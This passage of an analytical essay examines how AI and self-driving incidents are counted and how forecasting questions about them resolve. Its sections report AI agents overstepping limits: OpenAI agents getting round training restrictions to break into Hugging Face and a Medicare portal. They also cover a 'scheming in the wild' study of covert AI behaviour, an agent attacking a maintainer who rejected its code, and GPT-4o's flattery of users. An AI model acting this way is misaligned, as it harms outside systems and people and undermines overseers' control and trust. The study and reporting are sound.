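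Tesla defends its benchmark, the towing sample, as the closest federal match to its own way of tracking major collisions. That choice is reasonable, because one alternative covers only deaths and about 72% of the 2023 crashes in the other caused only property damage. But investigators for the towing sample also record whether air bags went off, so if Markey's description is right, Tesla could have narrowed the benchmark to match its own count.

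The crash rate also depends on the mix of roads, because city streets have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians per mile than highways. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla's overall crash rate could therefore get worse even if FSD improved on both kinds of road. Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles and that FSD is becoming less safe, but a change in overall miles per crash can't establish that on its own.

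Outsiders can't check the rate either. Electrek (2026) points out that crashes per mile may be falling or rising, and only Tesla has the mileage data needed to find out. A question such as "Will Tesla report fewer than one major collision per five million FSD miles?" can be resolved unambiguously from Tesla's web page, but the answer depends on Tesla's definitions as well as how its cars perform. It would be sensible to save a copy of Tesla's method when writing the question, in case the method later changes.

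### Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison

Waymo has published its comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. They used the General Order data to compare Waymo's crash rates with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle, road and location. They also sorted the crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections and crashes with cyclists.

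Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an air bag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Crashes of the same type in which an air bag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Across all crash types, suspected serious injuries or deaths were 85% less frequent. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase.

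These effects are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the intervals do not cover every kind of error. Waymo employees wrote the study, and Waymo supplied the mileage. They had to match Waymo's own crash reports with human crash figures that come mostly from the police. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars with worse brakes. That is appropriate for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced average traffic, but it makes the benchmark easier to beat than a sober professional in a new car. And 56.7 million miles is too few to measure deaths, because US drivers have only a little over one fatality per 100 million miles.

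By contrast, an analysis from Hunter College found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's taxi and ride-hail drivers, and over three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford. Professional drivers are a reasonable standard for a taxi service, but traffic is slower in New York than in most of Waymo's cities, and lower speeds make injuries less severe.

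The two results are also hard to reconcile. If Waymo's rate is 15% of the benchmark for ordinary drivers and 1.5 times the rate for New York's professional drivers, the professionals must have these crashes a tenth as often per mile as ordinary drivers. That difference seems too big, even if the professionals are better drivers and work on slower streets. The two analyses probably differ in which injuries they call serious, how they count crashes or which period they cover. Kusano and colleagues matched Waymo's cars to drivers in the same places, so their comparison is better evidence of whether Waymo is safer than the traffic around it.

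The main advantage of Waymo's data for a forecaster is that critics can rework them. Waymo publishes the crashes and the miles, so a sceptic can choose another benchmark and calculate a new result, which nobody can do with Tesla's report.

### Correcting for crashes that police never hear about

Many people don't call the police after a minor crash. NHTSA estimated in a 2023 study of the economic cost of crashes that 32% of injury crashes and about 60% of crashes with only property damage never reach police records. A benchmark based on those records will therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

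If police record *h* injury crashes per million miles and miss a share *u* of all injury crashes, the true rate is *h* / (1 − *u*). When *u* is 32%, the true rate is about 1.47 times the police figure. If police record 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, the corrected rate is therefore 2.94, and three invented fleets would compare with humans as follows.

| Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | Compared with 2.0, uncorrected | Compared with 2.94, corrected |
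|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25% more | 15% fewer |
| 1.0 | 50% fewer | 66% fewer |
| 0.2 | 90% fewer | 93% fewer |

The correction matters most when the fleet and human drivers have similar crash rates. It can turn a fleet that looks more dangerous than humans into one that looks safer, but it hardly changes a 90% reduction in crashes. Kusano and colleagues applied it to their benchmark for crashes with any reported injury. Without it, the 96% reduction they found at intersections would be about 94%, so Waymo's advantage there does not depend on the correction.

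The 32% estimate is uncertain, partly because it depends on asking people about crashes they did not report. NHTSA's earlier study, of crashes in 2010, put the share at 24%. Using that figure would change the 50% reduction in the table to 62% instead of 66%. The correction is also wrong for severe crashes, because police learn of nearly every death and most crashes that send someone to hospital. Multiplying serious-injury rates by 1.47 would therefore exaggerate how dangerous human drivers are. Kusano and colleagues left their air bag and serious-injury benchmarks uncorrected.

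The fleet's figure needs a much smaller correction, because robotaxi operators learn of most crashes from their own sensors rather than from the police. They can still miss an injury, for example if a passenger's neck starts to hurt the next day and the passenger never tells the company. If the fleet in the middle row missed 10% of its injury crashes, its true rate would be about 1.11, and the corrected reduction would be 62% instead of 66%. The 2025 order dropped some crashes with minor injuries. Kusano and colleagues' data end before that change, but the change alone could make robotaxis look slightly safer in later comparisons that use the General Order data.

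Comparing private cars with Level 2 systems to human drivers requires correcting both crash rates, because the cars' manufacturers miss crashes too. Suppose a manufacturer reports 1.0 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the fleet in the middle row, but has no telematics and learns of only a quarter of its cars' crashes. The cars' true rate is then 4.0, which is 36% higher than the corrected human rate. Correcting only the human rate would make the cars appear to have 66% fewer crashes than human drivers.

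## How incidents outside driving come to light

No regulator publishes a list comparable to NHTSA's crash data for failures by chatbots or office agents, so forecasters have to rely on news articles, user posts and whatever AI developers choose to disclose.

### News databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both depend on the news, but they collect it differently. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. It groups articles about the same event into one entry. By October 2025 the database held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD monitor searches established news outlets for reports of harm involving AI, so it doesn't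 rely on volunteers to notice them.

The OECD's method finds more articles but also more repeats. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the danger in general. The answer to a forecasting question about matching entries could therefore be about 25 times as high as the answer to one about separate cases.

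### A test against compulsory reports

For driving, researchers can check the news record against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports, month by month, with the driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. One of them works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, so the team had no obvious motive to make the database look bad.

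The two records had little in common. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Late news coverage doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. When the team shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

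They also sorted the months into six phases, such as "Rare Occurrence" and "Rapid Expansion", using each record separately. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which is close to no agreement beyond chance.

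The team concludes that the database alone can't recover the pattern in the DMV's reports. That seems right, but the test is harsh because the two records were certain to disagree in 54% of the months. The database had no incidents in those months, which put them in a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence". The DMV received at least one report every month, so none of its months could be in that phase. In the other months, the two records agreed about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance.

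Small numbers also lower the correlation, so it could never have reached 1. Suppose collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the database picked up a random 8% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.42, even with an unbiased database, because chance would have a large effect on each month's count. The actual correlation is well below that.

The two records also cover different events. The DMV's reports include minor bumps, but only in California. The database favours newsworthy crashes, and includes some from other places and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months, and any error in matching the months could have lowered the correlation. The comparison is a good reason not to use news counts to measure how often automated cars crash, but it doesn't show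 that the database misses serious crashes.

Abraham and colleagues also measured how long driving incidents took to appear in news reports. The mean delay was 170 days, but the figures in their delay model imply a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports probably account for much of the mean. Someone counting a year's driving incidents the following January would find most of them but could wait many months for the rest. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

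### The forecast that incidents will rise 6 to 11 times

The winning entry in an AI forecasting hackathon predicted that the number of incidents recorded each year could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. Starting from the 233 incidents recorded in 2024, that would mean roughly 1,400 to 2,600 a year. The team fitted a statistical model to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, giving extra weight to recent years and allowing for faster growth after 2021. In tests on 2022 to 2024, the model did much better than a simple average in 2024, when incidents surged, but it didn't beat the average in every year.

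The count may well rise that much, because people are using AI for far more things. But the team acknowledges that it is forecasting recorded incidents, and that one person compiled half the database's reports. The count could fall sharply if that person stopped, or jump if the database began collecting articles automatically, as the OECD does. The forecast's range is based on past growth and past errors, so it can't account for either change.

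Recorded incidents could rise eightfold even if each use of AI became safer. For example, if use grew 12-fold, harm per use halved and the probability of an incident being recorded rose by a third, recorded incidents would rise about eightfold (12 × 0.5 × 1.33 ≈ 8). The forecast would therefore be useful for deciding how many editors the database will need, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI will be.

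### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate how many of these chatbot failures the databases miss. For 2025, they found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD monitor. From company figures, they inferred that chatbots had failed US users in this way in about 4 million conversations.

The estimate starts with OpenAI's October 2025 report that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied the 0.15% to every week and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

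They then used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate what share of these conversations went badly, putting undesired replies at about 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, around four-fifths of that year's harmful conversations happened before August, so the total depends heavily on the 60% figure.

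That is also the least reliable number in the calculation. OpenAI measured undesired replies in what it called "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, but Mengesha and colleagues applied the result to all such conversations. Chatbots probably handle the easier ones better, so 4 million is probably too high. The team also assumed the 0.15% held for two years and for every company's chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over that time. And because the figure counts users each week, it can count a conversation that spans several weeks more than once, or miss a user's second conversation in the same week.

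Even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate, the databases would have recorded only a tiny fraction of the failures. But dividing six by 4 million would not give q, because the databases mostly record people who came to harm, while the estimate counts bad replies, most of which probably didn't lead to an injury. The recording probability would be much higher for a question about deaths than for one about replies.

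The choice of what to count also reversed the trend. Mengesha and colleagues labelled this problem "escalating" in their other 2026 paper, based on the database counts. Here they label it "mitigating", because relevant conversations tripled while harmful ones rose by only about 70%. They give "mitigating" a 59% probability, "escalating" 10%, and the trend being too unclear to classify 32%. The database counts also differ between the two papers. For 2025, one reports 17 matches in the AI Incident Database and 55 in the OECD monitor, while the other reports 12 and 77.

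### Conversations that users post online

Some users publish the evidence themselves. *Scheming in the wild* collected 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 to find screenshots or shared chats in which an AI system seemed to act against its user's wishes or hide what it was doing. A language model discarded about 95% of the posts, and a second model scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

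Three-quarters of these incidents scored 5, which meant that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was fairly minor or the post had some credibility problem. Only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer who maintains popular software rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But companies also released several new agents during those months, and the team had no measure of how much people used them. The systems may have behaved worse, or people may have given them more work.

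Searching posts on X can find an incident within minutes, while news databases can take months. It also finds incidents that journalists ignore, and the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents found this way. But X has many technical users, so the search finds more incidents with coding agents than with systems used in hospitals or schools. Employees often can't post about what happened at work, and some screenshots may be fake.

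A more basic problem with covert behaviour is that users can post on X only about what they notice. If agents became better at deception, the count of reported incidents could fall because users would miss more of the lies.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

Developers keep records of what their agents do, so they can detect failures that users never see, but only if somebody looks at those records. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into an Australian government portal with Medicare statistics. OpenAI was slow to recognise both intrusions.

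At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI described the events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in. Willison (2026) set out the dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 26 May, agents in training first gained indirect access to the internet, which they were not supposed to have. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and staff closed the route the agents had been using. OpenAI learned only later that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled that had already been cancelled because of the attack.

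People knew about the attack on Hugging Face before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In the meantime, a question about whether Hugging Face would suffer a break-in could have resolved Yes, but not one about a break-in by an AI agent.

The Medicare case took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent had been researching medical spending when it got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August, OpenAI had documented the breach internally during a review of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

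The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read it until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Coker reported the government's announcement on 24 September. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

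| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Between 26 June and 13 July, the period that outside investigators examined | 19 June |
| OpenAI's discovery | By 22 July | By 12 August |
| Notification | OpenAI made contact about the credentials, but they were already cancelled | 10 September, read on 11 September |
| First publication | By 22 July | By 24 September |
| Later disclosures | Other affected services on 29 July, technical reports on 26 August | OpenAI's account on 28 September, government messages on 23 November |

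The Medicare breach took about 97 days to become public. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented it, at least 29 more before OpenAI told the agency, and another 14 before the public learned of it. A law requiring faster notification would have shortened only the time between OpenAI documenting the breach and telling the agency.

Even the date given for the breach can vary. The prime minister said it happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). A date of 19 June could also be right, because it was still 18 June in San Francisco when it was early on 19 June in Canberra.

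OpenAI's review followed the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all. A major AI incident gives companies a reason to search their records, so forecasters should expect more past incidents to become public after one.

Incidents can also be hard to count. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*, reported on 29 July that the agents had also got into other services. Outside investigators later found that about 700 agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. A forecaster could count this as one incident, one per service or one per agent. Sidhu and colleagues list this problem among the field's unsolved problems.

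### OpenAI's published cases

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later OpenAI disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

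By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. A plot of these cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, months after the agents caused most of the incidents. The new internal process may also uncover more cases, so the number of disclosures could keep rising even if the agents improve.

These disclosures also make OpenAI look worse than a developer that finds fewer of its failures or keeps them private, much as telematics raises Tesla's crash count relative to other manufacturers'. The answer to a question about which AI company will have the most incidents in 2027 would depend partly on which companies publish them. Because the series is voluntary, OpenAI could also stop publishing it or change what it counts.

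### What outside investigators could see

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, covers 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

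Their report is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, particularly on what the agents were trying to do. But six days is much shorter than the year or more an NTSB investigation usually takes, and the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. METR wants investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR said a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete records of their activity, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

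OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it still had not disclosed everything. A forecasting question about what the agents did could probably have been resolved by then, but one about why they did it might have to wait for an investigation that nobody had agreed to carry out.

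News databases are even less useful for working out what caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need an agent's activity logs and information about how the developer built it and which tools it used. Public databases rarely contain any of this. If an agent emails a customer's private details to a stranger, a journalist who sees only the email can't tell whether the stranger hid instructions in a web page, the customer gave an ambiguous order, or the agent misread a clear one.

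Sometimes even the developer can't readily tell what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which began flattering users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, though none had alone. If so, no single log entry would have shown the cause, whereas a car's event data recorder can often show whether the driver braked.

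### What the reporting laws require

Laws in the EU, California and New York could make the record of AI incidents depend less on what developers choose to disclose. The EU AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk systems*, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*. The California and New York laws cover only a handful of developers of the most advanced models.

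| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, but see below |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
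| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority for the 24-hour reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, which complicates the start date for Article 73. Anyone writing a forecasting question about Article 73 reports should check which systems the rules cover on the relevant date.

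None of these laws requires anyone to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, and that nobody is required to combine them. California's emergency office must produce an annual summary from 2027, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated. The summary might settle a question about the number of reported incidents, but not one about a particular company or event.

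The definitions also exclude much of what happened in 2026. Under the EU Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach doesn't seem to meet any of these criteria. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted data.

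The breach would probably fall outside California's law too. The parts of the law's definition that cover loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) apply only when someone is injured, and the breach injured nobody. Another part covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is far more serious than anything that happened to the portal.

The law does cover one kind of event before it causes harm. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to this description, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions during training. But OpenAI could argue that the agents didn't deceive it, or that their actions didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. New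 York has adopted the same definition, so its shorter deadline means developers will have to report sooner, but not that they will have to report more kinds of incident.

California's first annual summary could therefore contain few or no incidents for 2026, although OpenAI alone had published 19 cases that year by mid-October.

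## How the wording of a question decides the result

Question writers choose which evidence will count as a Yes, though they can't make companies or governments publish more of it. What counts often depends on a few words that require somebody to reach a conclusion about cause.

Four questions about AI disasters differ in how they link the harm to AI. One on Metaculus is whether an "AI malfunction" will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. Another, by dschwarz and will_aldred, was about a disaster "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. The other two are on Manifold, where users bet play money on each other's questions. The price of a Yes bet serves as the forecast, and the user who wrote the question usually decides the answer. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* can also resolve Yes if there are 100 deaths, while *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000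 deaths by end of 2035?* requires a published statement of blame.

| Question | Words that need a finding | Who has to reach it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction (Metaculus) | "precipitated by AI malfunction" | Someone who knows how the system should have behaved | 80% in late 2025 |
| Cyberattack (Metaculus) | "widely attributed" | Officials, journalists and security firms, who need not be right | 1%, resolved No |
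| Billion-dollar (Manifold) | "direct consequence" of the AI's decisions, actions or output | The question's creator | 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030, as of October 2025 |
| Blame (Manifold) | "a primary cause" | An official body, or a major news organisation reporting a finding | 73% in February 2026 |

### What the words require

"Malfunction" is hard to establish from outside, because it depends on what the system was supposed to do. An earlier draft of a nearly identical question left the word out and asked about an event "precipitated by AI". In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a 2021 online discussion of that draft, a commenter brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software blamed for more than 100 deaths. The commenter did not consider MCAS to be AI, but imagined a similar system with a small AI component that worked reasonably well but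 was used badly. The commenter argued that the question should separate that case from one where the AI itself proved untrustworthy.

The Metaculus wording separates misuse from malfunction, since a working system that people misuse has not malfunctioned. Its criteria reportedly also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI.

A question about whether a cyberattack was "widely attributed" to AI can resolve Yes even if the attribution is wrong. If governments and newspapers had blamed AI for an attack in December 2024 and withdrawn the claim the following March, Yes would still have been the correct answer. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) didn't require wide attribution. It asked whether a major attack would use large language models "in some important way" before 2025. But somebody still had to discover what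 the attackers had used, and the question resolved No on 31 December 2024, the day it closed.

The blame question covers the "use or misuse" of an AI system, so it can resolve yes without a malfunction. That may partly explain why its probability was 73%, while Metaculus users gave 40% to a malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The blame question also runs four years longer, and only six people had traded on it.

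In December 2025 the question's creator added that deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars could accumulate to 1,000, even if the fleet was safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles and the fleet kills half as many. Over 200 billion miles, the fleet would kill 1,000 people and human drivers would have killed 2,000. If investigators blamed the software for all 1,000 deaths, the question would resolve Yes even though the fleet had reduced the number of deaths.

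### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also summarises Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, recommended attacking it that day. They also said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

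Others dispute that AI was to blame. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the analysts compiling target lists. They missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school. Bloomberg's later account is compatible with much of this, because software can pass on an analyst's old mistake.

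The Pentagon could clear up some of the dispute, but it had not published its findings by 26 November.

### Would Minab count?

The death toll is high enough for the malfunction question, but the evidence of a malfunction is weak. Maven recommended a site that the military's own records described as a military target, so it seems to have worked normally. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems in the war largely did what they were programmed to do. If staff relied on Maven too much, the exclusion for negligence probably applies. On the evidence public by late November, the answer would be No.

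A detailed Pentagon report could change that. The military missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If Maven had access to the note and should have shown it to users, investigators might call its failure to do so a malfunction. If the note was in a database that Maven never read, the software could have worked correctly and still recommended the school.

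Minab is a harder case for Manifold's billion-dollar question, whose creator, OlegEterevsky, counts each death as $10 million of damage. At that rate, the 157 deaths come to $1.57 billion. When a trader asked about people who fail to check an AI system although their contract requires it, OlegEterevsky called that a clear Yes, so human negligence does not rule one out. The fact that staff trusted Maven too much therefore counts against a Yes on Metaculus but does not prevent one on Manifold.

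But Eterevsky would hesitate to blame AI for faulty code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted, so the answer for Minab could depend on how carefully people checked the target. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike, while Bloomberg's sources said the civilian-harm specialists did not assess this target. Both accounts may be true, and the criteria don't specify how much checking is enough.

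The strike must also be one that would not have happened without the AI. Albergotti thinks the compound was probably on a list the US had built up over decades, in which case planners might have chosen it without the AI. However, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. With a slower process, someone might have had time to notice the school.

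Finally, the question excludes simple, narrow AI models. Maven combines computer vision with large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and public accounts do not show which component, if any, led to the recommendation.

Eterevsky resolves a year as N/A if it had at least one borderline event but no clear one. N/A seems to fit Minab best, although No is also defensible because the criteria exclude AI that serves only as a research assistant. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to have ruled on the case.

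The wording of two more Manifold questions gives a firmer answer. *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* excludes systems that only recommend targets. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* counts a failure as human error if a person using an AI system known to make mistakes reviews and approves its output.

Both main incident databases, however, include the strike. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) classifies it as an AI incident because, according to the entry's AI-generated explanation, AI sped up and informed the decisions, even though humans make the final ones. A machine-generated classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists AI as the main cause.

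| Question or database | Deciding condition | Does Minab count? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, malfunction | The AI behaved unexpectedly, without human negligence | Probably not |
| Manifold, billion-dollar | An advanced AI directly caused the harm, which would not have happened otherwise | N/A or No |
| Manifold, lethal strike | The AI chose the target and attacked without a human's final command | No |
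| Manifold, thousands of deaths | The AI was the primary cause, and no human signed off its work | Probably not |
| OECD monitor | AI contributed to the harm | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | News reports implicate an AI system | Yes |

The Minab strike killed too few people to qualify for the blame question, but its press coverage shows how people resolving that question could disagree about a larger disaster. International Business Times UK's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), mentions only an AI system as the cause. The article's summary lists outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing factors. Someone relying on the headline would have grounds to answer Yes on whether AI was "a primary cause", but the summary leaves that open.

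### What an N/A rule does to the price

Manifold refunds everyone's bets when a question resolves N/A, so traders can ignore that outcome when pricing a bet. If a year has a 10% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 30% chance of only borderline ones, which would resolve N/A, and a 60% chance of neither, a fair price for Yes is 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%. Someone who reads this as the chance of an AI disaster will miss the borderline cases, which are three times as likely as the clear ones.

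The price becomes even less informative after a borderline event. If traders were sure that Eterevsky would treat Minab as borderline, the option for 2026 could resolve only as Yes or N/A. Anyone who bet on Yes would either win or get a refund, so the price should rise towards 100%, even if nobody expected another disaster that year.

### Should questions follow the record or the world?

Some forecasters mainly want questions that everyone will resolve the same way. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, the Manifold user Scrooge McDuck complained that prices on human extinction "trade more like opinion polls", because nobody can collect winnings after an extinction. McDuck preferred questions about smaller disasters as a "more falsifiable" approach to AI risk.

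A question that counts deaths can still depend on judgement. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* requires the AI to have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. People could agree that ten million died and still disagree about whether the AI's actions fit that description.

Questions about a named record avoid most such arguments. Two people who look up the same field in the same file should get the same answer, and forecasters get their scores quickly. But a forecaster can do well by predicting the habits of whoever keeps the record. For example, whether the Pentagon will publish a finding against Maven depends mostly on what the Pentagon chooses to investigate and disclose.

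Questions about the world are closer to what people worry about, but sometimes even the people involved can't answer them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A US official had said that AI helped identify the targets of 85 strikes that night. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85.

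Other outcomes are too vague for anyone to judge. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The definition of catastrophe included over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A resolver could check the deaths and perhaps the losses, but not the intangible impacts.

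Record questions test forecasting skill better, since nobody can blame a bad score on the judge. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing disasters needs the probability of the disaster itself, which kills just as many people whether or not an agency attributes it to AI. That person should prefer a question about the disaster, even with an imperfect judge, to a record question.

### Remedies and their costs

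Question writers can name a source and resolve the question from a copy of its definitions and data saved on a stated date. Then changes to the definitions, like the new thresholds in NHTSA's order, and later edits to the data don't affect the result. A question that names a database, as Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* does, should also say which field must contain which value, because an entry may record only an allegation.

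A frozen copy of a database also preserves its errors. The AI Incident Database's entry on Minab rests on two articles, one of which has a headline saying that AI "got the blame" when the truth was more worrying. That headline casts doubt on the entry's machine classification, but a frozen copy would keep the classification even if an editor corrected it the next day.

The source used to resolve a question may also publish nothing. Manifold's *Will the Minab school strike be attributed to an Iranian missile* (2026) would resolve No if no credible investigation finished by 30 June. A No could therefore mean either that investigators blamed the US or that they hadn't finished.

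A grace period gives investigators time to publish by counting evidence that appears after the deadline for the event itself. Six months would have been enough for the Medicare breach, which took 97 days to become public, but not for the NTSB's finding on BlueCruise, which took 25 months. A grace period also means that forecasters wait longer for their scores and bettors can't use their money elsewhere in the meantime.

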